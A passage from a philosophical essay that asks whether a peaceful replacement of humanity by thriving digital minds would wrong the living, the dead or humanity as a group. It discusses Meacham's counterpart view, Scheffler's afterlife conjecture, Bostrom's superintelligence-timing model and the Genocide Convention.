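Parfit also distinguishes how good an outcome is from what people ought to do. Suppose Jack is 70 and about to die. We can give him one more year, or we can arrange that the next person to exist is Jane, who will live to 80, rather than Sally, who will live to 60. Parfit thinks the outcome with Jane is better, but he finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack. Someone could agree that successors at 90 would make the world better but deny that living people must give up much to create them. But Parfit warns that if each generation favours people who already exist, they may together wreck the Earth.

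### Pairing people across outcomes

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham starts from a version of minimising complaints. He defines a person's peak as the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, and an option's harm as the total amount by which people fall short of their peaks under that option.

Meacham's innovation is to change who counts as the same person. He borrows from David Lewis the idea of a counterpart, someone in another possible world who stands in for a person when we say what could have happened to them. Lewis chose counterparts by their similarity, but Meacham sets four rules for moral purposes:

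- Each person has at most one counterpart in each other outcome, and no two people share one.
- People who exist before the choice are paired with themselves.
- As many people as possible have counterparts.
- If several pairings satisfy these rules, we use one that makes the option's harm as small as possible.

He motivates this with Parfit's case of a 14-year-old girl who has a baby when she could have waited until she was 21. People naturally say that her decision was worse for her child, although waiting would have produced a different child. Under Meacham's rules the two children are counterparts, so the earlier child falls short of the peak welfare that the later one would have reached, and the girl should have waited.

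The same rules pair the 10 billion future humans with the 10 billion digital minds. Each human is at 60 but has a peak of 90, a shortfall of 30, so continuing humanity does 300 billion units of harm. The digital minds are at their peak, and an empty world has no one to fall short. The table gives the verdicts, with rankings for the two views that compare how good the outcomes are.

| View | Humans continue at 60 | Thriving successors at 90 | Empty world |
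|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Counterpart | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Parfit's Wide Principle | Second best | Best | Worst |
| Total | Second best | Best | Worst |

On the counterpart view, continuing humanity is thus wrong, as Shiller would want, but there is no reason to prefer thriving successors to nobody. The view does not favour machines or large numbers as such. If there were 100 billion digital minds with a welfare of 10 each, 10 billion of them would have human counterparts with a welfare of 60, so creating them would do 500 billion units of harm. It would then be permissible to have human children and wrong to create the machines.

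The verdict against humanity also depends on what else people could do. If they could choose only between 10 billion humans at 60 and nobody, the counterpart view would permit both. Human births are wrong on this view because people could create happier minds instead. Meacham discusses a case with the same structure, in which the options are nobody, a person at 5 and that person's counterpart at 10. He accepts that the third option makes the second wrong, and argues that any theory that respects common judgements must allow something like this.

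His example is a choice between ten people at welfare level 10 (the small world), ten at 10 with ten more at 5 (the mixed world), and twenty at 9 (the level world). Most people would allow either the small or the mixed world if those were the only two options. They would choose the level world over the mixed one, and the small world over the level one. If adding a third option never changed these verdicts, no option would be permissible when all three were available. The level world would rule out the mixed one, the small world would then be ruled out too because it is permissible only if the mixed one is, and the small world would rule out the level one. Meacham's view avoids this because, with all three available, choosing the small world does no harm, choosing the level world does 10 units and choosing the mixed world does 40.

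This defence shows that anyone who keeps those judgements must let the available options matter, but it does not make the verdict on human births easier to accept. That verdict implies that it was wrong to create a child with a good life because a machine with which she has nothing in common could have been happier. Thornley's point about Amy applies to this child too, since the complaint counts against creating her at all. Meacham wants his pairings to fit ordinary judgements about who is who, and grants that some readers may call the result only "person-affecting-ish". It is natural to pair the two children a mother might have, but if we refuse to pair a child with a digital mind, the counterpart view permits all three futures, as narrow views do.

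Choosing between designs for the successors raises the same problem as the twins, whom a couple minimising complaints is not permitted to have. Meacham accepts such verdicts, and thinks they seem strange only because we wrongly carry over our judgements from choices between two options. Suppose one design would put half of the 10 billion digital minds at 85 and the other half at 95, while a second design would put the first half at 86 and the other half at 94. Each design does 5 billion units of harm and creating no one does none, so people who could create either of these excellent populations would have to leave the world empty. Engineers with thousands of designs to choose from would often be in this position.

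Meacham also answers Holtug's objection that views like his require humanity to die out. He points out that a decision not to have children changes the future as much as a decision to have them, so nobody has reason to expect one to lead to more harm than the other. That works for a single couple, but if everyone stops having children and nobody succeeds them, there are no later people for the decision to harm. His better reply is to judge harm by each person's expected welfare. Parents whose child will probably have a good life would then do no harm by having it, even though a few such children turn out to be miserable. But this would not remove the objection to human births in the 60 and 90 case, because a human's expected welfare would still be 30 lower than a digital mind's.

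On the counterpart view, even small effects on living people could determine which outcome is required, because Meacham pairs living people with themselves. Suppose building successors would lower the welfare of each of the 8 billion people alive by 1 unit, and leaving nobody would not lower it at all. Thriving successors would then involve 8 billion units of harm and the empty world none, so people would be required to leave the world empty, however wonderful the successors' lives would be. Suppose instead that building successors does not lower anyone's welfare, but the prospect of having nobody after them lowers each living person's welfare by 1 unit, as it might if Danaher is right about the collective afterlife. The empty world would then involve 8 billion units of harm, continuing humanity 300 billion and thriving successors none, so people would be required to replace themselves with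 digital minds.

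## Effects on the people alive during the transition

The case for peaceful replacement assumes that ending births would not harm the 8 billion people now alive. None of them would die early, but their lives could still go worse. Whether that happens depends on how much of what people value during their lives requires other people to come after them.

### Scheffler's infertility scenario

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He thinks most people would be dismayed even though they would not live to see it, partly because the asteroid would kill everyone they love who was still alive.

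To see whether these early deaths explain all of the dismay, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. As in the standard case, everyone can live a normal lifespan. James imagines people so apathetic that the government has to open porn shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler finds this plausible, but he needs only a more modest claim, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. It says that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them.

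Cancer research is Scheffler's clearest example, since a cure may be generations away and would mostly benefit patients not yet born. Writers and scholars usually have future readers in mind, and people who keep up a tradition want it to outlast them. He also suspects, less confidently, that reading a novel or eating an excellent meal would lose some of its appeal, because we may think of a human life as part of a chain of generations.

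Scheffler's argument goes beyond the familiar point that it makes no sense to pursue a goal one cannot reach. He agrees that nobody would search for a cure that no one would live to use, but he finds it surprising that people work happily towards goals they expect to be reached only after they die. A researcher's work would seem pointless to her if no one lived after her, even though the prospect of her own death does not make it seem so. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

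If he is right, the standard case harms people even if the children who are never born lose nothing. The researcher is worse off because there will be no patients.

### How far the conjecture carries over

The people in James's novel become infertile, whereas people in the standard case choose to stop having children. Someone who gladly made that choice might feel no despair. But people can choose to be childless while counting on others to have children, as Sidgwick's celibates did. If everyone does this, they all lose a future they were relying on, even though nobody took it from them. So even if everyone chose voluntarily, they may not be content with the result.

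People might also get used to the idea of being the last generation. Scheffler considers the objection that the people in his scenario react as they do only because they grew up expecting humanity to endure. Those who had always known that they were the last generation might mind it no more than we mind being mortal. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, and thinks it at least as likely that they would never develop confidence in their activities in the first place. Nobody has observed such a generation, so both predictions are guesses.

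Other philosophers expect less damage. Susan Wolf thinks people who knew they were "all in this together" might find a new solidarity, and Harry Frankfurt argues that whatever we value for its own sake could keep its value. In *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, Gray (2017) likewise thinks value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios.

Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, asks how people ought to react to humanity's coming end, rather than how they would. He imagines an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that humanity is infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much as they would have otherwise. Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to find it less worth making because the tradition of sculpture will end. He argues that most people are in a similar position, since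 the most common jobs at every income level mainly serve people who already exist.

People whose work depends on the future could switch to other work. In Timmerman's terms, a new project compensates a person if it makes her life at least as valuable as she had reasonably expected it to be before she heard the news. A cancer researcher could move into fighting global poverty and save hundreds of children. Demand for therapists would also rise, and people would no longer need to save resources for later generations.

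Timmerman's argument is persuasive for the early decades of the standard case, but weaker for the later ones. He assumes that as many people are alive as today and that most have many years left, and he accepts that opportunities to compensate would shrink along with the population. If thriving successors are coming, the last humans may also have reason to leave resources for them, so they could not use everything up.

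Timmerman also thinks people could rightly lament the ending even if it left none of them worse off overall. He compares them to a family who study art history for years to prepare for a visit to the Louvre, which burns down the night before they arrive. They see other sights and have a better holiday than they had planned, but they still have reason to be sorry. Similarly, someone who turned down jobs and saved money to have children has lost something central to who they are, however well the rest of their life goes. Timmerman thinks teachers and children's doctors would have similar reasons for regret. By the definition of harm used here, such people are harmed only if nothing makes up for the loss.

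A defender of replacement can also point out that humanity will die out eventually, so some generation has to be the last. Danaher reports a related difficulty that Mark Johnston raises for Scheffler. If the value of our lives depends on later people having valuable lives, and the value of theirs depends on still later people, then life resembles a Ponzi scheme that must eventually collapse. But even if a last generation is inevitable, ending births now would make the present generation the last. Its members would be worse off than if births had continued, and they would not benefit from strangers in the distant future being spared the same fate.

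### Growing old with nobody younger

The harms of the standard case would fall mostly on the young, since a person who was 75 when births stopped would live to see almost none of them. Twelve years after the last birth, primary schools would have no pupils. After about 50 years, hardly any woman could still bear a child, so it would be too late for people to change their minds. After 70 years, everyone alive would be at least 70, and somebody would still have to grow food, mend pipes and nurse the sick.

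Scheffler observes that few of us hope to outlive everyone we love. If we die first, we avoid that grief, and we can think of the future as a place where people will remember us. He compares the future to a party one has to leave early. The last people could not think of the future in this way, and many would spend their final years in mourning.

David Benatar wants humanity to die out, but in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he recognises that a sudden end to births could be very hard on those who remain. In what he calls phased extinction, people go on having children for a time, in smaller and smaller numbers, so that fewer people are left at the end. Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, so he justifies these extra births by the greater harm they might prevent to people who already exist.

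Suppose the youngest generation numbers 2 billion, and every couple from then on has one child. The next generation has 1 billion members and the one after that 500 million. After 30 halvings, or about 900 years, one or two people are left, and about 2 billion more people have lived in all. Each generation has half as many younger people to look after it, which is hard but manageable, and only a handful of people grow old with nobody younger. Benatar has to weigh the harm of being born, for these additional 2 billion people, against the suffering their births prevent. Those who think an ordinary life does not harm the person who lives it can simply prefer the slower ending.

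Even if humanity ended slowly, people would still be harmed by knowing that nobody will come after them. Torres, who argues that extinction is bad because of the process of Going Extinct, says that a last generation can suffer in ways that other generations do not. The last humans could not hope that other people would survive and rebuild, as people dying in a war or famine usually can.

The frustrated wish for grandchildren is less dramatic, but it would be much more common. A woman of 70 whose two sons remain childless may be much worse off than if they had become fathers. They have not wronged her, since they do not owe her grandchildren. Ordinarily she could still enjoy a niece's baby or help at the local school, but in the standard case there are no babies or schools, because other families have also stopped having children. A defender can still say that nobody wronged her, but not that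 the end of births did her no harm.

### Whether artificial company would help

Machines could meet the need for practical care most directly. A robot that lifts patients, cooks and grows food helps the last humans whether or not it feels anything. If machines can do this work, the last humans need not face the worst material hardships feared for the final decades.

Danaher thinks that artificial offspring could also supply what Scheffler believes people would miss. The infertility scenario troubles us even though the people who will never be born are strangers. Danaher infers that we want later beings to share our ways of thinking, values and projects, but that they need not be biologically human. To test this, he imagines that the next generation will consist entirely of robots with hopes like ours, and that a catastrophe will destroy them 30 days after we die. He expects readers to feel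 much the same dismay as in Scheffler's version. If a reader feels much less, then it does matter to that reader that later people are human.

He adds that artificial offspring might continue our projects better than human children could, because they could be less prone to disease, have stronger wills, and survive long journeys to other planets. But he does not want them to be superintelligent. He thinks their abilities should be within or only slightly beyond the human range, because minds very different from ours might stop caring about what we care about. This is hard to reconcile with the hopes of people like Faggella, who looks forward to kinds of bliss that humans cannot conceive of. The more a successor exceeds us in this way, the less reason the last humans have to think it will carry on their work.

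Danaher says that people can have both biological and artificial offspring. In the standard case, his argument therefore shows only how successors might soften the effects of a decision people made for other reasons.

Loneliness is harder to judge than practical care. Danaher thinks we can infer whether artificial beings are conscious only from how they behave, as we do with other people. If so, the last humans might find unfeeling companions entirely convincing. But Danaher also reports Scheffler's remark that if we were considering a pill that would make us falsely believe in future generations, we would not be persuaded that our lives would keep their value. Similarly, a widower whose companion feels nothing may be less lonely, but he does not have the friend he thinks he has. If the companion does have experiences, he has a real friend, though not the spouse he lost.

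Artificial company helps least when someone wants grandchildren, because she usually wants her own son's child. The artificial offspring Danaher describes could be created as adults and might not need parents. But designers could give them a childhood, and some people would surely love them, as adoptive grandparents love their grandchildren. Even so, a good relationship can leave a person's wish for a different one unsatisfied.

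### Wishes about what happens after death

The harms discussed so far all affect people while they are alive. Suppose an archivist spends 40 years cataloguing village records for future historians and dies happy, expecting that many people will use her work. Births stop a year later, and nobody ever opens the catalogue. Whether the catalogue going unused made her life worse depends on what well-being is. If well-being consists only of experiences, her life was as good as it seemed to her, but if it consists of getting what one wants, she failed to get something she wanted very much.

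Scheffler argues that people care about more than their experiences. A person who learns of the asteroid is distressed because the earth's destruction already matters to them, so the distress cannot be the reason it matters. This is convincing, but it does not show that the destruction is bad *for* them, because people can care about many things that do not affect how well their own lives go. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines wishing that a stranger he meets will recover from an illness. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, his wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone any better.

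A natural response is to count only a person's wishes about their own life. The archivist's wish seems to qualify, because it concerns whether her work achieved anything. A parent's wish for their family to continue may qualify too. A general wish that there should always be people seems much closer to Parfit's wish for the stranger. According to one abstract, *On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) defends a similarly personal desire for successors. On this view, people reasonably want others to think about them and their work after they die, but that desire can be overridden, especially if the successors would suffer.

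Many people want their projects or families to outlast them. On a desire-based account of well-being, the end of births would harm these people even if they never learned of it. But Benatar and others want humanity to die out, and continued births would frustrate their hopes. Anyone who counts frustrated wishes as harms has to count theirs too. This weakens the objection to replacement but does not remove it, because probably far fewer people want humanity to die out.

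### Harm without violence

The standard case rules out killing, force, and machines taking what people need to live. But people may still lose what they need to raise children. Suppose a couple earns 60,000 a year, spends 40,000 on housing, food and energy, and could raise a child for another 15,000. Digital minds then bid up the price of land and electricity until the couple's basic costs reach 50,000. The couple is still comfortable, and nobody has threatened them or passed a law against them, but they can no longer afford the child they wanted.

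The couple are worse off than they would have been, so they have been harmed. It is less clear whether anyone has wronged them. Buyers often push up prices for other people without wronging them, and a family outbid for a house usually has no complaint. But being unable to have a family at all is different from losing a particular house, and the couple might reasonably reject rules that let all of society drift into that position when some of the new wealth could have prevented it.

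The effect on the couple would depend heavily on what they own. If they own their home and some shares in the companies that run the digital minds, rising prices may make them richer. If they rent, the same prices may leave them childless. Successors might also make children cheaper by providing free tutors and nurses. A fall in births could therefore mean that people want fewer children, or that they can't afford the children they want. One way to tell is to ask people whether they would have children at the old prices. If most would, the ending is nonviolent but not voluntary in the sense the standard case requires.

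A slow squeeze is also easier to excuse on person-affecting grounds than a sudden one. If prices rise over 100 years, the original decision to create digital minds did not harm the people who then want children, on a narrow person-affecting view, because of the non-identity problem. But decisions made once those people exist can still harm them. For example, a government that refuses to share land or money with them leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

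### What the living might gain

The transition might also benefit people now alive. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates how much they could gain from machines far more capable than humans. He asks when existing people should want such machines, given that the machines might cure ageing or kill everyone, but he does not defend replacing humanity. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

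He calls his perspective person-affecting, and it is in effect presentist, since it considers only people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including the moral status of digital minds, although he thinks they matter. His model therefore does not account for whether the machines would thrive or suffer.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

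(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful machines only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, his formula for the best launch date gives a delay of about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. More elaborate versions allow for people caring less about distant years or valuing extra years less the more they already have. Many favour moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

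In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis is almost entirely about living people's well-being and pays little attention to what they want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother might want to delay the launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might want to speed it up for her sake, and he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. But this covers only relatives who already exist, so the model leaves out the concern Haggstrom says he has for future generations. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have such preferences.

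A person-affecting theory can count the wish that humanity should continue, because people now alive have that wish, if fulfilling it is good for them. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as some number of extra years of their own life, and that humanity survives unless the launch kills everyone. The highest risk at which launching is still better for them would then be as follows.

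| Life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Survival of humanity worth nothing | Worth 40 years | Worth 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 94% | 57% |
| 60 years | 33% | 20% | 2% |

Someone who cares about humanity's survival as much as about their own remaining 40 years would therefore still accept a very high risk in the first row. The wish for humanity to survive greatly changes how much risk they would accept only if it is very strong or the medical gains are modest. If a successful launch led people to stop having children, that wish would go unmet whether the launch succeeded or failed. In the first row, the highest acceptable risk for people who valued humanity's survival as much as 1,000 years of their own life would then fall from 57% to 26%.

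Haggstrom's other objections would remain. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed for the chance to live to 1,000. In the simple model, anyone who wanted only a longer life would accept that risk. Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. One of his models allows for such caution, but this changes the results only moderately. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

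Average life expectancy can also hide large losses to most people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models could stand for the share of people expected to die. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of the population and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years. That is slightly more than the present 40, so the simple model would favour the launch. Scanlon's contractualism, however, would have to consider the overwhelming complaint of the 97%.

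The gains would also be uneven. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people lose less by waiting. In the standard case the young also bear most of the burden of being the last generation, so they could be asked to accept both an early launch that suits their grandparents and an old age with nobody younger.

The possible gains do not depend on ending births. Medicine that kept people young could treat parents as well as the childless, and people who lived for centuries would have far more time to have children. Long lives count in favour of replacement only if people cannot have them without giving up children, as in Parfit's thousand-year case, or if there is not enough room for both the very old and the newly born.

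## The dead and humanity as a group as possible victims

The argument that peaceful replacement wrongs nobody assumes that it does not wrong the dead. Someone who thinks every wrong needs a victim can still reject this assumption, because the dead, unlike children who are never conceived, once existed. Humanity as a group also exists. If ending births wronged either the dead or the group, it would have a victim even if everyone now alive were content with it.

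### How the living can wrong the dead

Suppose a man promises his dying sister that he will publish her memoirs, then burns them after the funeral. Most people would say that he wronged her, although she no longer existed when he burned them. The philosopher George Pitcher argued in 1984 that the victim is the person who was once alive. As Hauskeller explains in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), Pitcher thought it clear that people can slander and betray the dead.

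Pitcher also thought that events after a person's death can harm them. He counted anything that goes against a person's more important interests as a harm, whether or not they ever learn of it. One of his examples is Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. The fact that William would die young was then a misfortune for Berkeley even while Berkeley knew nothing about it, and it would still have been one if Berkeley had died first. Pitcher denied that the future changes the past in such cases. If the world blew up under Ronald Reagan's successor, he wrote, that would make it true that Reagan was already the second-to-last president during his own term.

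Hauskeller objects that if this was already true, there could not have been another president afterwards, so the future would be fixed. He adds that on Pitcher's view no life would ever be complete. An author's masterpiece might burn after his death, a secret copy might make him famous 200 years later, and everyone might have forgotten him again after 1,000 years, so his life would have become worse, then better, then worse. Pitcher could reply that the value of the life never changed and people only slowly found out what it was. The objection about a fixed future is not decisive either, because a coin that will land heads could still have landed tails.

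Hauskeller agrees that the living can wrong the dead. He compares wronging people to remembering them, which we can do after they die, and harming them to kicking them, which we cannot. Epicurus held that everything good and bad lies in sensation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A defender of replacement cannot rule out the dead as victims just by siding with him. His view would imply that the sister cannot be harmed, but her brother would still have broken his promise to her.

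Nobody now alive has promised the dead to have children, though, so any wrong to them would have to come from something else.

### Sacrifices made for posterity

Kaczmarek and Beard think our obligation to the dead comes from the sacrifices they made. Their main example is Jeff, who needs a liver transplant through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael, although Michael is no worse off than if Jeff had looked after himself.

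In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that ending humanity would wrong people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Their principle is that if someone makes a great sacrifice that duty did not require, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good. They hold that ending humanity would do this to past people by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

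Suppose an engineer ruined her health a century ago to build a dam that supplies a valley with water and electricity. If births stop, the dam will eventually serve no one. On this account, letting that happen wrongs the engineer because it cuts short the good she made possible.

Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that nobody can betray a trust without a prior agreement, and that we have no agreement with our ancestors. She argues that if she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would set up a college fund for their children, and they spent it on a new kitchen, they would not have betrayed her. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours would have betrayed her, though perhaps with good enough reason. In their view, a person who makes a sacrifice trusts others to respond to the moral reasons it creates, even without an agreement.

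Finneron-Burns also asks when the living have done enough to make a sacrifice worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that there is no such point, because a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and more is always better. In their view, whether someone has a duty to help depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without their help, how much they would give up by helping, and how well the duty fits the burdens they are already inclined to take on.

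She also criticises the argument for relying on an unsupported assumption that existence can benefit people. Kaczmarek and Beard do assume this, as they did in Rosa's case. They point out that we are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war during the Cold War, although many of us would never have been born if it had happened, and so cannot say that we are better off. But they deny assuming that there is a moral reason to create anyone. In their view, people may recognise that future lives could be wonderful, make sacrifices to bring them about, and then have a complaint if others let the chance go.

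Gratitude supports the idea that existence can be good for someone, but it does not show that declining to create more beneficiaries wrongs a benefactor. Suppose Jeff stops drinking, lives another 30 years, and decides against having children, which he could have had only because of Michael's liver. If Michael had hoped for such children, the principle implies that Jeff wrongs him, at least slightly. Kaczmarek and Beard could say that Jeff's choice is justified, as in the kitchen case. Many people would deny that it needs justifying. They can hold that Jeff owes it to Michael not to squander the extra years, but does not owe him more people to enjoy the benefits.

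The argument seems stronger when someone made a sacrifice so that humanity would continue. If astronauts gave their lives to deflect an asteroid, and a year later everyone agreed to have no more children, the astronauts' families might well feel that the living had wasted the sacrifice. Even then, it would have been far from wasted, because the astronauts saved 8 billion people from an early death.

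### Unfinished business without a victim

Kaczmarek and Beard call their principle the Unfinished Business Account. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, uses nearly the same name for a different idea. He takes it from Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if humanity's exciting story stopped soon. Knutzen is sceptical of duties to past people and sets them aside. He thinks early extinction would be bad because it would leave people's valuable projects unfinished.

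Knutzen's main example is science, which can come closer to its goal of systematically comprehending nature. He assumes that art has no such goal, so people can continue it but cannot complete it. He also separates progress from welfare. Even if discovering a unified theory of the physical forces made future people no happier, he thinks it would make humanity's future more meaningful, and that this gives us some reason to want it. If humanity ever finished all its valuable projects, this reason to continue would disappear, though there might be others.

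Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. When the last runner crosses the line, the whole team wins, including runners who have died. He says outright that the value he has in mind is impersonal, so it matters that someone carries on the work, whoever it is. He thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution. So although the dead might seem to be victims, since a runner who has finished her leg can complain if the next one sits down, his argument gives no objection to peaceful replacement on a strict person-affecting view.

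### Digital heirs

If replacing humanity would wrong the dead only by wasting their sacrifices, replacement by digital minds might not wrong them. The engineer's dam could power thriving successors for centuries after the last human died. If those successors lived better lives than humans would have, they might make her sacrifice more worthwhile than human descendants could. Anyone who thinks we must get as much good as possible out of past sacrifices may then have a reason to favour replacement.

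Other sacrifices would not benefit digital minds. A doctor who caught smallpox while vaccinating villagers protected people with bodies, and digital minds cannot catch the disease. But her work has already saved many lives, and a world without humans would have no smallpox victims. Unfeeling machines could run on the dam's electricity, but it would benefit nobody, so in the engineer's case a world of such machines would be no better than an empty one.

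Knutzen writes of "future human beings" carrying on the work, but his reason for valuing science does not depend on their being human, since thriving nonhuman successors could also work out how nature operates. He allows that a shared project may be meaningful only if enough of its participants find it meaningful. Machines that feel nothing would presumably not meet that condition, even if they completed physics.

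Humanity's successors could remember the dead more easily than they could benefit from what the dead did. A digital archivist could publish the sister's memoirs and correct slanders about her, which is all that her brother owed her. But a memorial to Michael would not make up for Jeff's drinking. If the dead have a claim that their sacrifices should do some good, the successors cannot satisfy it by keeping records.

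### Whether the dead can require births

A farmer who died in 1850 may have wanted his family to go on for ever, and digital minds would not count as family to him. Philosophers who think events after death can harm people usually rely on what Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, calls the Desire Principle. It holds that an event harms a person if it makes false something they want to be true. In David Boonin's example, Alice wants her husband to scatter her ashes on her favourite mountain, but he flushes them down the toilet. On this principle he harms her, and Asker assumes the harm occurs while she is alive and has the desire.

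The principle needs limits, because people change their minds. If Chris wanted for years to hear rock music on his 50th birthday but came to prefer easy listening shortly beforehand, it seems wrong to say that friends who play easy listening are harming him. Asker defends a version that ignores desires people have abandoned but counts those they kept until death, since dying is not a change of mind. The farmer's wish would therefore count.

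Even so, a wish that counts towards someone's welfare does not always create a duty. If a grandmother died longing for her grandson to become a priest, the Desire Principle implies that he harms her by becoming a plumber, but few people think he must give up plumbing. Having a child is at least as personal a decision, and the living never agreed to fulfil the wishes of the dead.

Kaczmarek and Beard agree that the wishes of the dead do not bind the living. They think the living must respond instead to the reasons that a sacrifice creates. They also say that nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than they made themselves. That limit alone would not excuse a woman who does not want a child, because some of her ancestors gave their lives, which is a greater sacrifice than having a child. But they add that our obligations to the past should broadly fit our long-term interests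 and our idea of a good life, and pregnancy and parenthood would not fit hers. The dead might at most have a claim that societies should help people who do want children. If almost nobody wanted any, replacement would wrong the dead in one respect but could still be permissible.

### Humanity as the victim

Humanity is easier to treat as a victim than possible children are, because it already exists and what people do affects how long it lasts. It would exist in both of the outcomes being compared, whereas a possible child would exist in only one. Treating a group as the victim can also seem to avoid the non-identity problem. A policy that impoverishes a minority over 100 years may leave no later member worse off, yet it seems natural to say that the policy harmed the minority.

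It is harder to say whether a group can fare badly when no member does. Pruss (2013) imagines a monster that will eat one person, chosen by a dart thrown at random at a target. Each point on the target belongs to one person. Round-eared people have half of the target and pointy-eared people the other half, until a racist reassigns the points so that the round-eared have 99%. Each person still has exactly one point, so nobody's own risk has changed, but the chance that the victim will have round ears has risen from 50% to 99%. Pruss concludes that the racist has harmed the round-eared as a group.

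The case works only with infinitely many people. With 100 people of each kind, if the round-eared had 99% of the target, each of them would have a bigger share of it, and so a bigger risk. The case also involves someone being eaten, so while it may show that a group's risk is more than the sum of its members' risks, it does not show that a group can lose out when nothing bad happens to anyone in it.

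### What the Genocide Convention covers

The law seems to offer better evidence. Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. These acts include killing and, in clause (d), imposing measures "intended to prevent births within the group". The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, uses the same wording (University of Nottingham, *Imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group*).

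The clause shows that the states that adopted it thought people could destroy a group without killing anyone, by preventing its next generation. It does not show that ending births is wrong when nobody imposes it, and a nation whose members freely choose to have no children commits no crime under it. People whom a government sterilises or forbids to marry are living victims, and there are no living victims in the standard case.

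The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, once had thousands of members and now have only a handful. The Genocide Convention protects religious groups, so a government that had sterilised the Shakers to get rid of them would have committed genocide. But the Shakers chose celibacy, and hardly anyone thinks they wronged Shakerism by doing so.

The Genocide Convention does not list humanity among the kinds of group it protects. If a few people secretly put a contraceptive in the world's water, they would prevent births in every nation and religion, but it is debatable whether they would intend to destroy any of those groups "as such". This may be only a gap in the law, since it would be strange if sterilising one nation were a grave crime and sterilising all of them were not.

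### Reducing the group's loss to its members'

The Convention also leaves open why destroying a group is worse than committing the same acts against unconnected people. May (2012), in *Harms to Identity and Status of a Group's Members*, looks for the answer in what members lose. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, he thinks groups do not exist independently of their members but matter because they give people an identity and a place in society, both of which a survivor of a destroyed people has lost. May does not find this account completely satisfying, but it explains much of the horror without treating the group itself as a victim.

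Other writers look for victims outside the group. Macleod (2012), in *An Alternative Approach to the Harm of Genocide*, argues that genocide damages humankind. *A nation destroyed* (2017) proposes that it deprives us of possible ways of experiencing and understanding the world. Luban, in *Group Rights, Group Intentions, and the Value of Groups*, thinks that what matters is the value of groups to their members and to outsiders. When one nation disappears, the people who remain lose something. When humanity disappears, the only outsiders are animals and any successors, who might have enjoyed human company even if they thrive without it.

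A language can die out without anyone being cruel or dying early, so it is a useful comparison. Suppose a language has 5,000 speakers, and every family freely decides to raise its children in the national language. The last speakers will have nobody to talk to in it, and a granddaughter will be unable to read her grandmother's letters. They can regret this, and perhaps complain. Linguists will lose something too. But few of us would say that the speakers also wronged the language itself. In the standard case there will be no granddaughter, so even fewer people can complain.

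The comparison with a dying language also shows how free choices can lead to a result that hardly anyone wants. Each family may switch languages only because the others are switching, although all of them would have liked the old language to survive. Similarly, couples might have no children because there are no playmates, schools or other parents nearby. They would have a good reason to ask for a joint effort to make parenthood attractive again, but the losses would fall on the couples themselves.

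*Social groups and normative individualism* argues that groups can be subjects of moral concern in a way that does not reduce to concern for individuals, though it accepts that only individuals matter ultimately. *Group rights and shared interests* casts doubt on whether a group can have well-being at all. Finneron-Burns objects that if humanity benefits simply by lasting longer, it would do better with one human who lived for two billion years than with six billion people living together over the next 5,000. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that humanity's good depends on more than how long it lasts. They draw on Frick's account of humanity's final value, but such value need not be good for humanity in the way that health is good for a patient.

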